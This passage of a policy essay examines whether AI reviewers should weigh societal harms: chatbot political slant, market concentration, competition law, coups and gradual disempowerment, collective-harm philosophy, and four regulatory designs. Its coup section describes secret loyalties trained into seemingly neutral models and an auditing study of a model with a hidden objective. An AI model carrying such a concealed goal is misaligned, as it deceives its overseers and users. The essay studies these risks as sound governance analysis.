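That vagueness also worries people who think officials should not judge public debate at all. A regulator that can penalise companies for harming civic discourse needs some idea of what healthy discourse looks like, and a government might decide that criticism of itself is unhealthy. A company that fears a fine may remove lawful posts or make its chatbot refuse political questions. The dispute has become diplomatic. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country, and accused him and four other Europeans of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.

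Hacker and colleagues describe related criticism from legal scholars that the Act lists systemic risks without defining the term, which leaves room for political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. There is also no agreed measure of harm to civic discourse, comparable to a bank's capital ratio, that an accused platform could dispute.

Leaving the matter to companies lets them steer debate instead. X could change how Grok explained abortion posts with one line of instructions, and users had no say in it. Still, people can leave a company's service more easily than they can escape a government's rules. This is a good reason against letting officials decide which opinions a chatbot may express, but a weaker reason against letting them require companies to disclose how they influence opinions.

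Some tests don't require the reviewer to decide who is right. A reviewer can give a model posts from both sides of a debate, tell it to preserve their meaning, and measure whether it changes one side's posts more than the other's, using what each writer meant as the standard. A reviewer can likewise check whether a company has given its chatbot undisclosed instructions to promote a policy, or whether people's unaided skills decline after they use it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could detect it by regularly asking the same questions and looking for politicised changes.

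These tests work less well when a chatbot answers in its own words. A model should tell everyone that human activity is warming the climate, even though its answers will then all lean the same way. An auditor who demanded equal treatment for both sides would make the public less well informed, but exempting climate change would require an official judgement about what is true. A reviewer with no power to order changes could instead publish the answers for others to debate. This would protect free speech better than fining companies for biased answers, but it would do little about a company willing to accept the criticism.

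## Concentration of power through AI

A chatbot that treats both sides of every political question fairly can still make its owner more powerful. Suppose 50 million people let one company's assistant write their letters, choose their insurance and fill in their tax returns, and it does this well. A reviewer who looked for injured or misled users would find none. But the company could decide which insurers get customers, and ministers whose departments relied on the assistant might hesitate to fine the company.

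Worries about AI concentrating power combine three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a few companies may own so much of the chips, models and capital that everyone else has to accept their terms. The second is that a small group could use AI to replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. The third is that people may hand over so many decisions to AI that hardly anyone, perhaps not even the companies' owners, has much influence left.

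### Market power in late 2026

Few companies can afford to build the most capable models. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Investors still valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The chip supply is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips.

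Falling prices are evidence against concentration of power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate is steady, a customer who waits six months for the same performance pays less than a third as much (1/√13 ≈ 0.28). Customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed models.

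Companies with market power usually make large profits, but both Anthropic and OpenAI had operating losses in the third quarter. These losses don't prove that they lack market power, because a company may accept losses now to dominate later. Still, the market for ordinary uses of AI looks fairly competitive so far, while the supply of chips looks much less so.

A lead of a few months matters more for political power than for prices. A shop can wait half a year for a cheaper customer service chatbot, but a government facing a rival with better cyberweapons may not be able to wait. Public prices also give no information about models that companies keep for themselves. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of leading companies consider certain models too powerful ever to release.

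### What competition law can examine

Regulators already review mergers for their aggregate effects. A common measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. Five companies with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% score 2,250. If the two smallest merge, the score rises by 2 × 15 × 10, or 300, to 2,550. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the score by more than 100, to a level above 1,800. They could therefore oppose a merger between two blameless companies because of its effect on the whole market. An IRB or the FDA can rarely object on such grounds.

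Now suppose that the largest company doubles its share to 60% without a merger, because its model is better, and the others shrink in proportion. The score reaches about 4,040, but regulators have no merger to review. American and European law both let a company become dominant by offering a better product. Both forbid it to shut out rivals with certain tactics, but the authorities have to prove that it used them, which can take years.

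American courts also define harm narrowly, mostly asking whether customers face higher prices, worse quality or less innovation. The assistant with 50 million satisfied users would do well on all three measures.

Since 2025, competition authorities have looked at several AI cases:

- In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit rivals' access to computing power and engineers, but the report did not order anyone to change anything.
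- In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but in the authority's view it had not acquired control.
- In September 2025, a US judge who had found that Google illegally protected its search monopoly barred it from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become serious competitors in search.
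- In December 2025, the European Commission began to investigate whether Meta was shutting other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

These cases mainly protect rivals' access to customers, data and computing power. They may also prevent some political influence, but the authorities did not have to consider that effect.

Legislatures can write competition law to cover political influence. In the UK, ministers can ask the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) whether a media merger would leave too few people in control of the news. In 2018 the CMA found that 21st Century Fox should not take full control of the broadcaster Sky as planned, because the Murdoch family would gain too much influence over public opinion and politics. The CMA did not have to find that Sky had misled viewers. Lawmakers could write a similar test for AI companies, but it would not cover a company that grew without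 buying others.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could make it easier to seize or keep political power. Nobody can do either alone. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, the president would need far fewer people to agree.

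"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that appear neutral, and the army or civil service could then adopt those models. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning or hacking. A head of state could try to seize power in these ways, and so could the leaders of an AI company.

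There is good evidence that refusals matter. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it attributed the quick vote partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

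An experiment partly supports the secret-loyalty route. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The hidden objective was to get high marks from the system that scored the model's answers, which is very different from loyalty to a would-be dictator, but the result suggests that such loyalties are possible and that auditors need more than a customer's access to find them.

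The remaining premise, that AI could replace most of the people a coup requires, is a forecast. Software can already do some of an official's work, but holding a capital city takes physical force. A force of machines would need people to build, fuel and repair it for some time yet, and those people could also refuse to cooperate.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful capabilities. A coup is a crime, but criminal law mostly applies once someone has planned or attempted one. An army could test the systems it buys, but no general law requires an outsider to check a model for secret loyalties before its developer releases it or, more importantly, uses it internally.

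### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that, unlike in a coup, people could permanently lose control without anyone intending it, and without a sudden jump in what AI can do. The argument has six steps, some much better supported by evidence than others.

| Step | Present support |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will. | Ample historical evidence, including terrible failures |
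| They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's labour and thinking. | Good historical examples, though scholars dispute how general the pattern is |
| If AI replaces that labour and thinking, people lose influence of both kinds. | A forecast, supported by analogy |
| Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. | Mostly a forecast |
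| Loss of influence in one area spreads to the others. | Historical cases, such as the tobacco industry's use of its money to shape policy and attitudes |
| People end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to feed themselves. | A forecast |

The most original part of the argument concerns the dependence on people's labour and thinking. Consumers buy about 70% of what the US economy produces, and workers receive about 60% of its income, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Companies make things people want, such as coffee, because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, people would lose those wages, and companies would have less reason to care what former workers wanted. Some other measures show labour's share falling since about 2000, before generative AI existed, so it is less stable than the argument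 suggests. But it has not collapsed, and employment figures so far show less hiring of young people in some occupations, not the replacement of workers in general.

For states, Kulveit and colleagues rely on an analogy with countries that live on oil revenue. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and one that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. The evidence from oil-producing countries only partly supports this analogy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that greater reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that a harmful effect appeared after the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Existing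 institutions seem to matter a great deal, so countries that already have good ones may be at less risk.

The analogy does show a problem with the usual remedy for job losses. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can buy coffee again, but their income now comes from a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the policy restores people's economic position by making them more vulnerable politically.

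In the milder version of the scenario, output rises, people grow richer, public services improve and crime falls, while people make a smaller share of the decisions. Citizens might tell a reviewer that they were better off. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want new measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, AI's share of national income, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.

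*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption looks safer than it did when Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, though progress in mathematics and software does not prove that AI can replace nurses or electricians. I think a more serious objection is that if AI systems stay obedient, power passes to the few people who give them orders, rather than everyone losing it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee closely, which may be true but is another forecast.

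### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a more general account of slow catastrophe by distinguishing decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up.

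In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with. The scenario leads towards a visible breakdown, whereas gradual disempowerment could continue indefinitely in a country that seemed to work.

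Chains of failure are well documented in electricity grids and in finance, as when British pension funds were forced to sell bonds in 2022. The claim that AI's various harms would combine in this way rests on a thought experiment. Kasirzadeh also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so a reviewer could accept the account and still not know whether society was close to one.

No reviewer is required to find out whether AI is concentrating power. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider may decide not to assess this risk, and companies' own risk thresholds mostly concern sudden events. Financial regulators look for cascading effects, but only those that threaten finance.

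### The November 2026 dispute

Company leaders have begun to argue about this in public. In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," Ball said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on the lecture, says the views are Ball's own, not OpenAI's.

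On 25 November, Mills reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing its decisions will lead to deaths. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", but that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

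Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

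The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman had also used the words "terrible idea" about a gradual handover earlier that month.

Amodei distinguishes governing from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is less clear in a tax office where AI assesses every return, drafts the new rules and advises the minister on appeals. Each of these is a task, and the minister still signs everything. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence in much this way, so a promise never to hand over governance might not prevent that loss of influence.

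On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, which indicates how capable it is but not how many decisions people have handed to it.

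Amodei announced smaller but more definite measures that day. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, also credits competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". Competition does limit market power, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as a main reason people will lose influence, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Breaking up the largest AI company might therefore reduce its owners' power but speed up the handover of decisions to AI. Competition law could also obstruct the remedy, since agreements between rivals to limit their products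 are generally suspect under it. Companies that wanted to agree on a limit would face less legal risk if a government set it or authorised the agreement.

### Reviewers who depend on companies

Anyone checking such limits would need extensive access from the companies. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Such access would be a real improvement, because the team with only a customer's access failed to find the hidden objective. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, so an evaluator who expects to need it again next year has a reason to soften criticism of the company.

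Evaluators who work inside a company risk becoming reluctant to challenge it. Before the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners based at the largest banks. It later asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what had gone wrong, and his 2009 report described supervisors who were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. These examiners had legal powers that no AI evaluator in the United States has.

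Data can create the same dependence, as it does for economists who use Anthropic's figures to study jobs. Financial dependence is the easiest kind to fix, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on how. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In the experiment, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose some factories for a different system. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers made several changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

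Under the White House accord, each AI company will hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did. A central fund could pay the auditors instead, and a public body could assign them. A second auditor can recheck some of their findings, such as whether a filter still blocks questions about pathogens. Findings about concentration of power would be much harder to recheck because nobody has agreed on what the first auditor should measure.

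## Whether reviewers should weigh societal effects

Even an auditor with full access to a company and no reason to please it would need to know whether a tiny effect on each of millions of people should count against a product. Moral philosophers have argued about such effects since at least the 1970s, mostly using imaginary cases. Reviewers would add up different things depending on which philosopher's answer they followed.

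### The harmless torturers

The best-known case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As the writer Julian Sanchez summarises it, a thousand torturers each flip a switch that puts a different victim in agony. Parfit then changes the machines so that each torturer adds a little current to all thousand victims at once. No victim can feel one torturer's addition, but together the additions cause the same agony as before. Each torturer can say, "My turn of the dial made no difference." Parfit thought they acted no less wrongly than before.

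An AI developer could offer the same defence. If twenty chatbots each make public debate slightly worse, nobody would notice an improvement if one of them were shut down.

Parfit answered that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why an act belongs in the set if it makes no difference to the harm. Christopher Kutz proposed that people share responsibility when each intends to do their part in a joint project. His account may fit the torturers, but not twenty developers who are trying to put each other out of business.

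Adam Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, attacks the defence using a hypothetical machine with one victim and power levels from 0 (no discomfort) to 1,000 (horrible discomfort). He compares two lotteries for deciding the victim's level, each with a thousand equally likely tickets. The first has tickets for levels 0 to 999. The second has tickets for levels 1 to 1,000, so each ticket is one level higher than its counterpart in the first.

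The defence assumes that one extra level never makes the victim worse off, and that an act is permissible if it is certain not to make her worse off. If both assumptions were true, it would be permissible to swap the milder lottery for the harsher one. But both lotteries contain tickets for levels 1 to 999, so the swap only replaces a ticket for no discomfort with a ticket for horrible discomfort. That makes the victim worse off, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

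Elga's proof does not address the weaker defence that one contribution might matter but probably won't. The usual reply is to average the harm over all the contributions. If a thousand turns of the dial put a thousand people in agony, the average turn does as much harm as putting one person in agony. According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky doubts that averages settle the matter, partly because supply chains have buffers. A supermarket that always orders too much chicken may order the same amount after one customer becomes a vegetarian. Competition between AI companies is a little like a buffer, because customers who lose one model can switch to another.

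These puzzles are about someone who controls one dial. A regulator can make a rule for every dial, and that rule does make a difference. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Elizabeth Kahn, 2023) gives three reasons why governments handle such harms better than individuals who hold back on their own. Governments can share out duties and burdens more fairly, more people will obey a law than follow an informal norm, and a government can pick one rule where several would work.

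A reviewer who judges products one at a time has some of this power but may not notice it. If she approves one chatbot because its effect alone is undetectable, she will have to approve the other nineteen for the same reason, so she should consider what would happen if she approved all twenty.

### Complaints that belong to individuals

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism seems to give reviewers less reason to consider societal effects. Under this theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Each objection must concern the principle's effect on a single person, so people cannot combine their complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Scanlon's example of a choice between giving an innocent person electric shocks and interrupting a televised match that millions are enjoying. However many viewers there are, none has as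 strong a complaint as the person who would get the shocks.

A contractualist reviewer would look for the person with the strongest complaint instead of calculating a total. She could still weigh societal effects, because Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than single acts. A torture victim can object to a principle that lets everyone turn the dial, because together they cause her agony even if each adds only a thousandth of it. Similarly, a citizen can object to a principle that lets every developer tilt political debate, since she has to live under the government that results.

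Parfit thought the ban on adding complaints together gave absurd results. In one of his cases, everyone will die at 30 unless we act. We can either let one person live to 70 or let that person and a million others live to 35. The one person would lose 35 years under the second option, while each of the others would lose only five under the first. None of the million has as strong a complaint as the one person, so a strict contractualist would have to help only that person.

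Risk is harder for contractualists to handle, because almost any useful activity eventually kills somebody. A pedestrian who dies in a blameless car accident has a stronger complaint than anyone a driving ban would inconvenience. Most contractualists now avoid the conclusion that driving should be banned by asking, at least in part, what each person could have accepted beforehand. Barbara Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that nobody can regulate ordinary risks without making trade-offs that depend on how many people are affected.

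Judging each person's risk beforehand can still give a different answer from adding up gains and losses. Suppose a model saves each of 10 million people $50, while 2,000 of them lose careers worth $100,000 each. The total gain is $500 million and the total loss is $200 million, so a reviewer who compares totals would approve the model. If everyone faces the same 1 in 5,000 chance of losing a career, each person's expected loss is $20, and all of them have reason to accept the risk. But if the 2,000 all come from a group of 20,000 translators, each translator has a 1 in 10 chance of losing a career, which is an expected loss of $10,000 in return for $50. The translators could reasonably object unless part of the gain went to compensating them.

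Both approaches therefore give a reviewer reason to study combined effects. They differ on harms that stay tiny for each person, such as an extra minute a day spent deleting spam, and on whether a large enough total gain can justify ruining a few people.

### Whether anyone can forecast the effects

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Reviewers therefore have the most influence over a product before its release, when they have the least information about its effects.

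Recent forecasts of AI progress suggest that the information is very poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most.

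Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. But the median prediction for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 percentage points too low.

To assess societal harm, reviewers need to predict what people will do with a model, which is a different problem from predicting its test scores. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. That was fairly easy to predict over so short a period, and the forecast would not have helped anyone anticipate the fall in hiring of young people.

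AI might help reviewers predict societal effects. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. But a reviewer needs answers to conditional questions, such as how many trainees firms will hire if she approves a model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

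A conditional forecast can be correct and still mislead reviewers about what an approval would cause. If companies tend to launch models when business is booming, hiring may rise after approvals even though the models reduce it. Researchers are testing whether AI can tell causation from correlation using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens, which reviewers can't do with a labour market.

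The best reply to these objections is that a product's benefits to society are as hard to forecast as its harms, and some reviewers already count the benefits. Poor forecasts are a reason to make decisions that can be changed later. Collingridge thought his dilemma was manageable if institutions adapted to new evidence. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends that officials governing AI act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, watch what happens and revise the rules.

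Waiting for evidence also carries a risk. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that an intervention that would have prevented a harm early on may no longer work by the time the information is complete. A company could reduce this problem by releasing a model in some regions before others, so that statisticians could compare hiring between them. The comparison would be rough, because rivals would be selling similar models in all of those regions.

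### Unelected experts and contested values

A reviewer who weighs lost jobs against cheaper services, or free speech against accuracy, is making a choice that voters usually leave to politicians they can remove. Expertise in testing models does not help much with that choice.

Excluding societal effects from review is also a value judgement. Fry argues that deciding what counts as a risk always involves a judgement about whose interests matter, and that the usual definitions tend to neglect marginalised groups. On that view, a narrow remit excludes some interests entirely without anyone having to justify the exclusion.

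This does not entitle experts to choose the figure. A legislature can decide which effects count, experts can measure them, and an elected minister can make the final decision and answer for it. Britain already divides the work roughly this way when it reviews media mergers. The arrangement is less suitable when politicians have a stake in the result. A minister may not mind, for example, that a popular chatbot flatters the government. Experts should therefore at least be free to publish what they find about effects on public opinion and political power.

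### Objections as a veto

Every additional effect that a reviewer must consider gives opponents another ground for objecting or suing. Some of those opponents will be competitors, who gain from six months' delay even if they lose the case. Delay also hurts people who would have benefited from the product, and they are often as hard to identify as the people the product might have harmed.

Kahn raises a moral version of this worry. When well-off people move into a working-class district, their moves sometimes add up to harm. A government could prevent this gentrification by forbidding well-off people ever to rent or buy a home there. But people who wanted to move could reasonably reject that rule if a less restrictive one would also protect the residents. The same objection would apply to a ban on every AI product that might contribute to some social harm.

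The risk of blocking beneficial products depends more on the review procedure than on the number of effects reviewed. If a product has to pass a separate test for each effect, one bad result can stop it however large its benefits are. A reviewer who weighs all the effects together can approve a product that does some harm. Lawmakers can also set a deadline after which the product goes ahead, and can tell courts to check only whether the reviewer considered the evidence. Deadlines need care, because a company could answer questions slowly until the deadline passes.

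### One product and a whole sector

A reviewer cannot fairly blame one company for what an entire industry does. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987) made a similar criticism of Parfit in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, arguing that he assumed too easily that people could trace chains of harm and assign responsibility for each act within a set.

Kahn replies by separating the question of who caused the harm from the question of who should now do something about it. In her example, 20 people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release chemical B and 40 release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but the three react to produce a gas that kills six people. Nobody can say which of the 90 caused the deaths. One of Parfit's principles would put the whole duty on the 20 who release A, because they are the smallest group that could have prevented the gas.

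Kahn thinks giving a duty only to the 20 is unfair to them and unreliable, because the plan fails if any one of them disobeys. Suppose each person independently has a 95% chance of obeying. If only the 20 have a duty, the chance that nobody releases A is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If all 90 have a duty, the gas is prevented when everyone in at least one of the three groups obeys, and the chance of that is about 56%. If enforcement raises each person's chance of obeying to 99%, the chance of preventing the gas when all 90 have a duty rises to about 98%.

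For AI, this supports duties for every large developer, such as reporting how customers use its models or paying into a retraining fund in proportion to sales. A regulator could impose these without proving that any one company had put anyone out of work. Refusing to approve one company's product because of the total effect would be much harder to justify, especially if its rivals could keep selling theirs.

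### Four designs

Governments could assign the work of reviewing societal effects in four main ways, and could combine them.

| Design | Main powers | Evidence needed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the existing reviewer's remit | Refuse a product or attach conditions | Tests and forecasts before release | Delays products over effects it cannot predict |
| Add a separate body for system-wide effects | Recommend or order measures across an industry | Comparable data from many companies | Finds a problem but cannot make anyone act |
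| Require monitoring, with thresholds that trigger action | Take steps agreed in advance | Regular statistics | Misses effects that nobody chose to measure |
| Leave it to legislatures | Tax, spend, ban, and decide which harms count | Enough to persuade a majority | Acts after the change is hard to reverse |

Proposals to license AI like medicines come closest to giving a product reviewer a wider remit. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for a licensing body.

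Whether a licensing agency would consider societal harm depends on the test Congress gives it. The agency would mostly consider injuries from intended use if Congress copied the test for medical devices, but a test like the one for tobacco would also cover effects on people who never use the product. Licensing could also worsen one societal harm, the concentration of the industry, because large companies can afford a long application more easily than small ones.

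Smuha borrows her remedies from environmental law, and they fit more than one design. She wants compulsory impact assessments that the public can comment on, which would widen product review. She also wants public bodies to collect and publish independent information about AI's effects on society, which is a form of monitoring. Finally, she would give people the right to get information, to have a say in decisions, and to sue without showing that AI had harmed them personally. The right to sue would let people challenge societal harm even when it has no particular victim, but it would also make the veto easier to use.

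In 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a separate body, the Geotechnology Stability Board, to look for threats from AI to stability between countries. It would be modelled on an international body that monitors threats to the financial system and, like most such bodies, would depend on national regulators to act on its warnings.

Proposals to govern AI as a complex system mostly call for monitoring. Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as an experiment by mapping how companies and institutions influence one another, simulating the rule, watching its real effects and revising it. Paz also warns that companies adapt to rules, for instance by splitting or renaming a product so it falls outside a regulated category. Compliance can then improve while the harm moves somewhere less visible. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* adds that people may be unable to check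 a widely used system by hand. If thousands of firms use a trading tool with the same flaw, automated oversight may be necessary, despite its own risks.

Thresholds could define serious harm before anyone has money at stake in a particular result, but they work only if the right information is reported. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law and the EU AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a report on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. A threshold that counts only harms that have already happened may be reached too late to prevent irreversible ones.

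Leaving the matter to legislatures has the most democratic support, and only legislatures can create a new tax or benefit. Their weakness is what *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. Better advice might help a little. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. The office studied the likely effects of new technologies but could not make members act on its findings.

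### A fictional release under each design

Imagine that a company releases Quill, a general-purpose model that can do most of a trainee accountant's work. When people ask it to polish letters about a proposed inheritance tax, it also makes the letters slightly more favourable to the tax. Four competing models have similar abilities and the same slant.

Accountancy firms normally hire 30,000 trainees a year, spread evenly across the quarters. After Quill's release, hiring is 5% below normal in the first quarter, 12% in the second, 18% in the third and 22% from then on. Official figures appear two months after each quarter ends. These numbers are invented, and the timings below depend on them.

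| Design | When it detects or predicts the fall in hiring | Trainee posts already lost | Whether it finds the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider remit | Before release, as an uncertain forecast | 0 | Yes, if it tests edited letters |
| Separate body | Month 8 | About 2,200 | Probably, after comparing the five models |
| Monitoring with thresholds | Month 14 | About 5,400 | Only if somebody set a threshold for it |
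| Legislature | Month 14, with a law in force at month 36 | About 17,500 by month 36 | Only if someone else reports it |

The product reviewer handles Quill's slant best. She gives Quill letters from both sides, measures the difference in how it treats them, and makes the company correct it before release. For jobs, she has only a forecast, which ranges from no effect to 10,000 jobs lost a year. Refusing Quill would save few of them because rival models can do nearly the same work. She therefore approves it and has no reason to review it again until the next version.

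The separate body has no data on release day. In month 8 it receives the second quarter's figures, combines them with usage data from all five developers, and finds that trainee hiring has fallen most at firms that use AI heavily. It recommends a subsidy for trainee posts, which the finance ministry can refuse. Its staff also compare letters edited by the five models and find that all the models lean in the same direction. A reviewer who had tested only Quill would not have known this.

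Under the monitoring design, the law triggers a subsidy when trainee hiring stays at least 15% below normal for two quarters in a row. The third and fourth quarters meet that condition, officials learn this in month 14, and the subsidy starts without another debate. Firms could delay the subsidy by relabeling existing junior staff as trainees. The slant continues because nobody thought to set a threshold for edited letters.

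A legislature acting alone hears about the missing trainees when newspapers report the annual figures. It holds hearings, argues about whether interest rates are to blame and passes a law that takes effect at the end of the third year. It can do more than any of the other bodies, for example by taxing AI companies to pay for training. But if the inheritance tax has passed narrowly in the meantime, the politicians who won that vote have little reason to find out whether Quill helped them.
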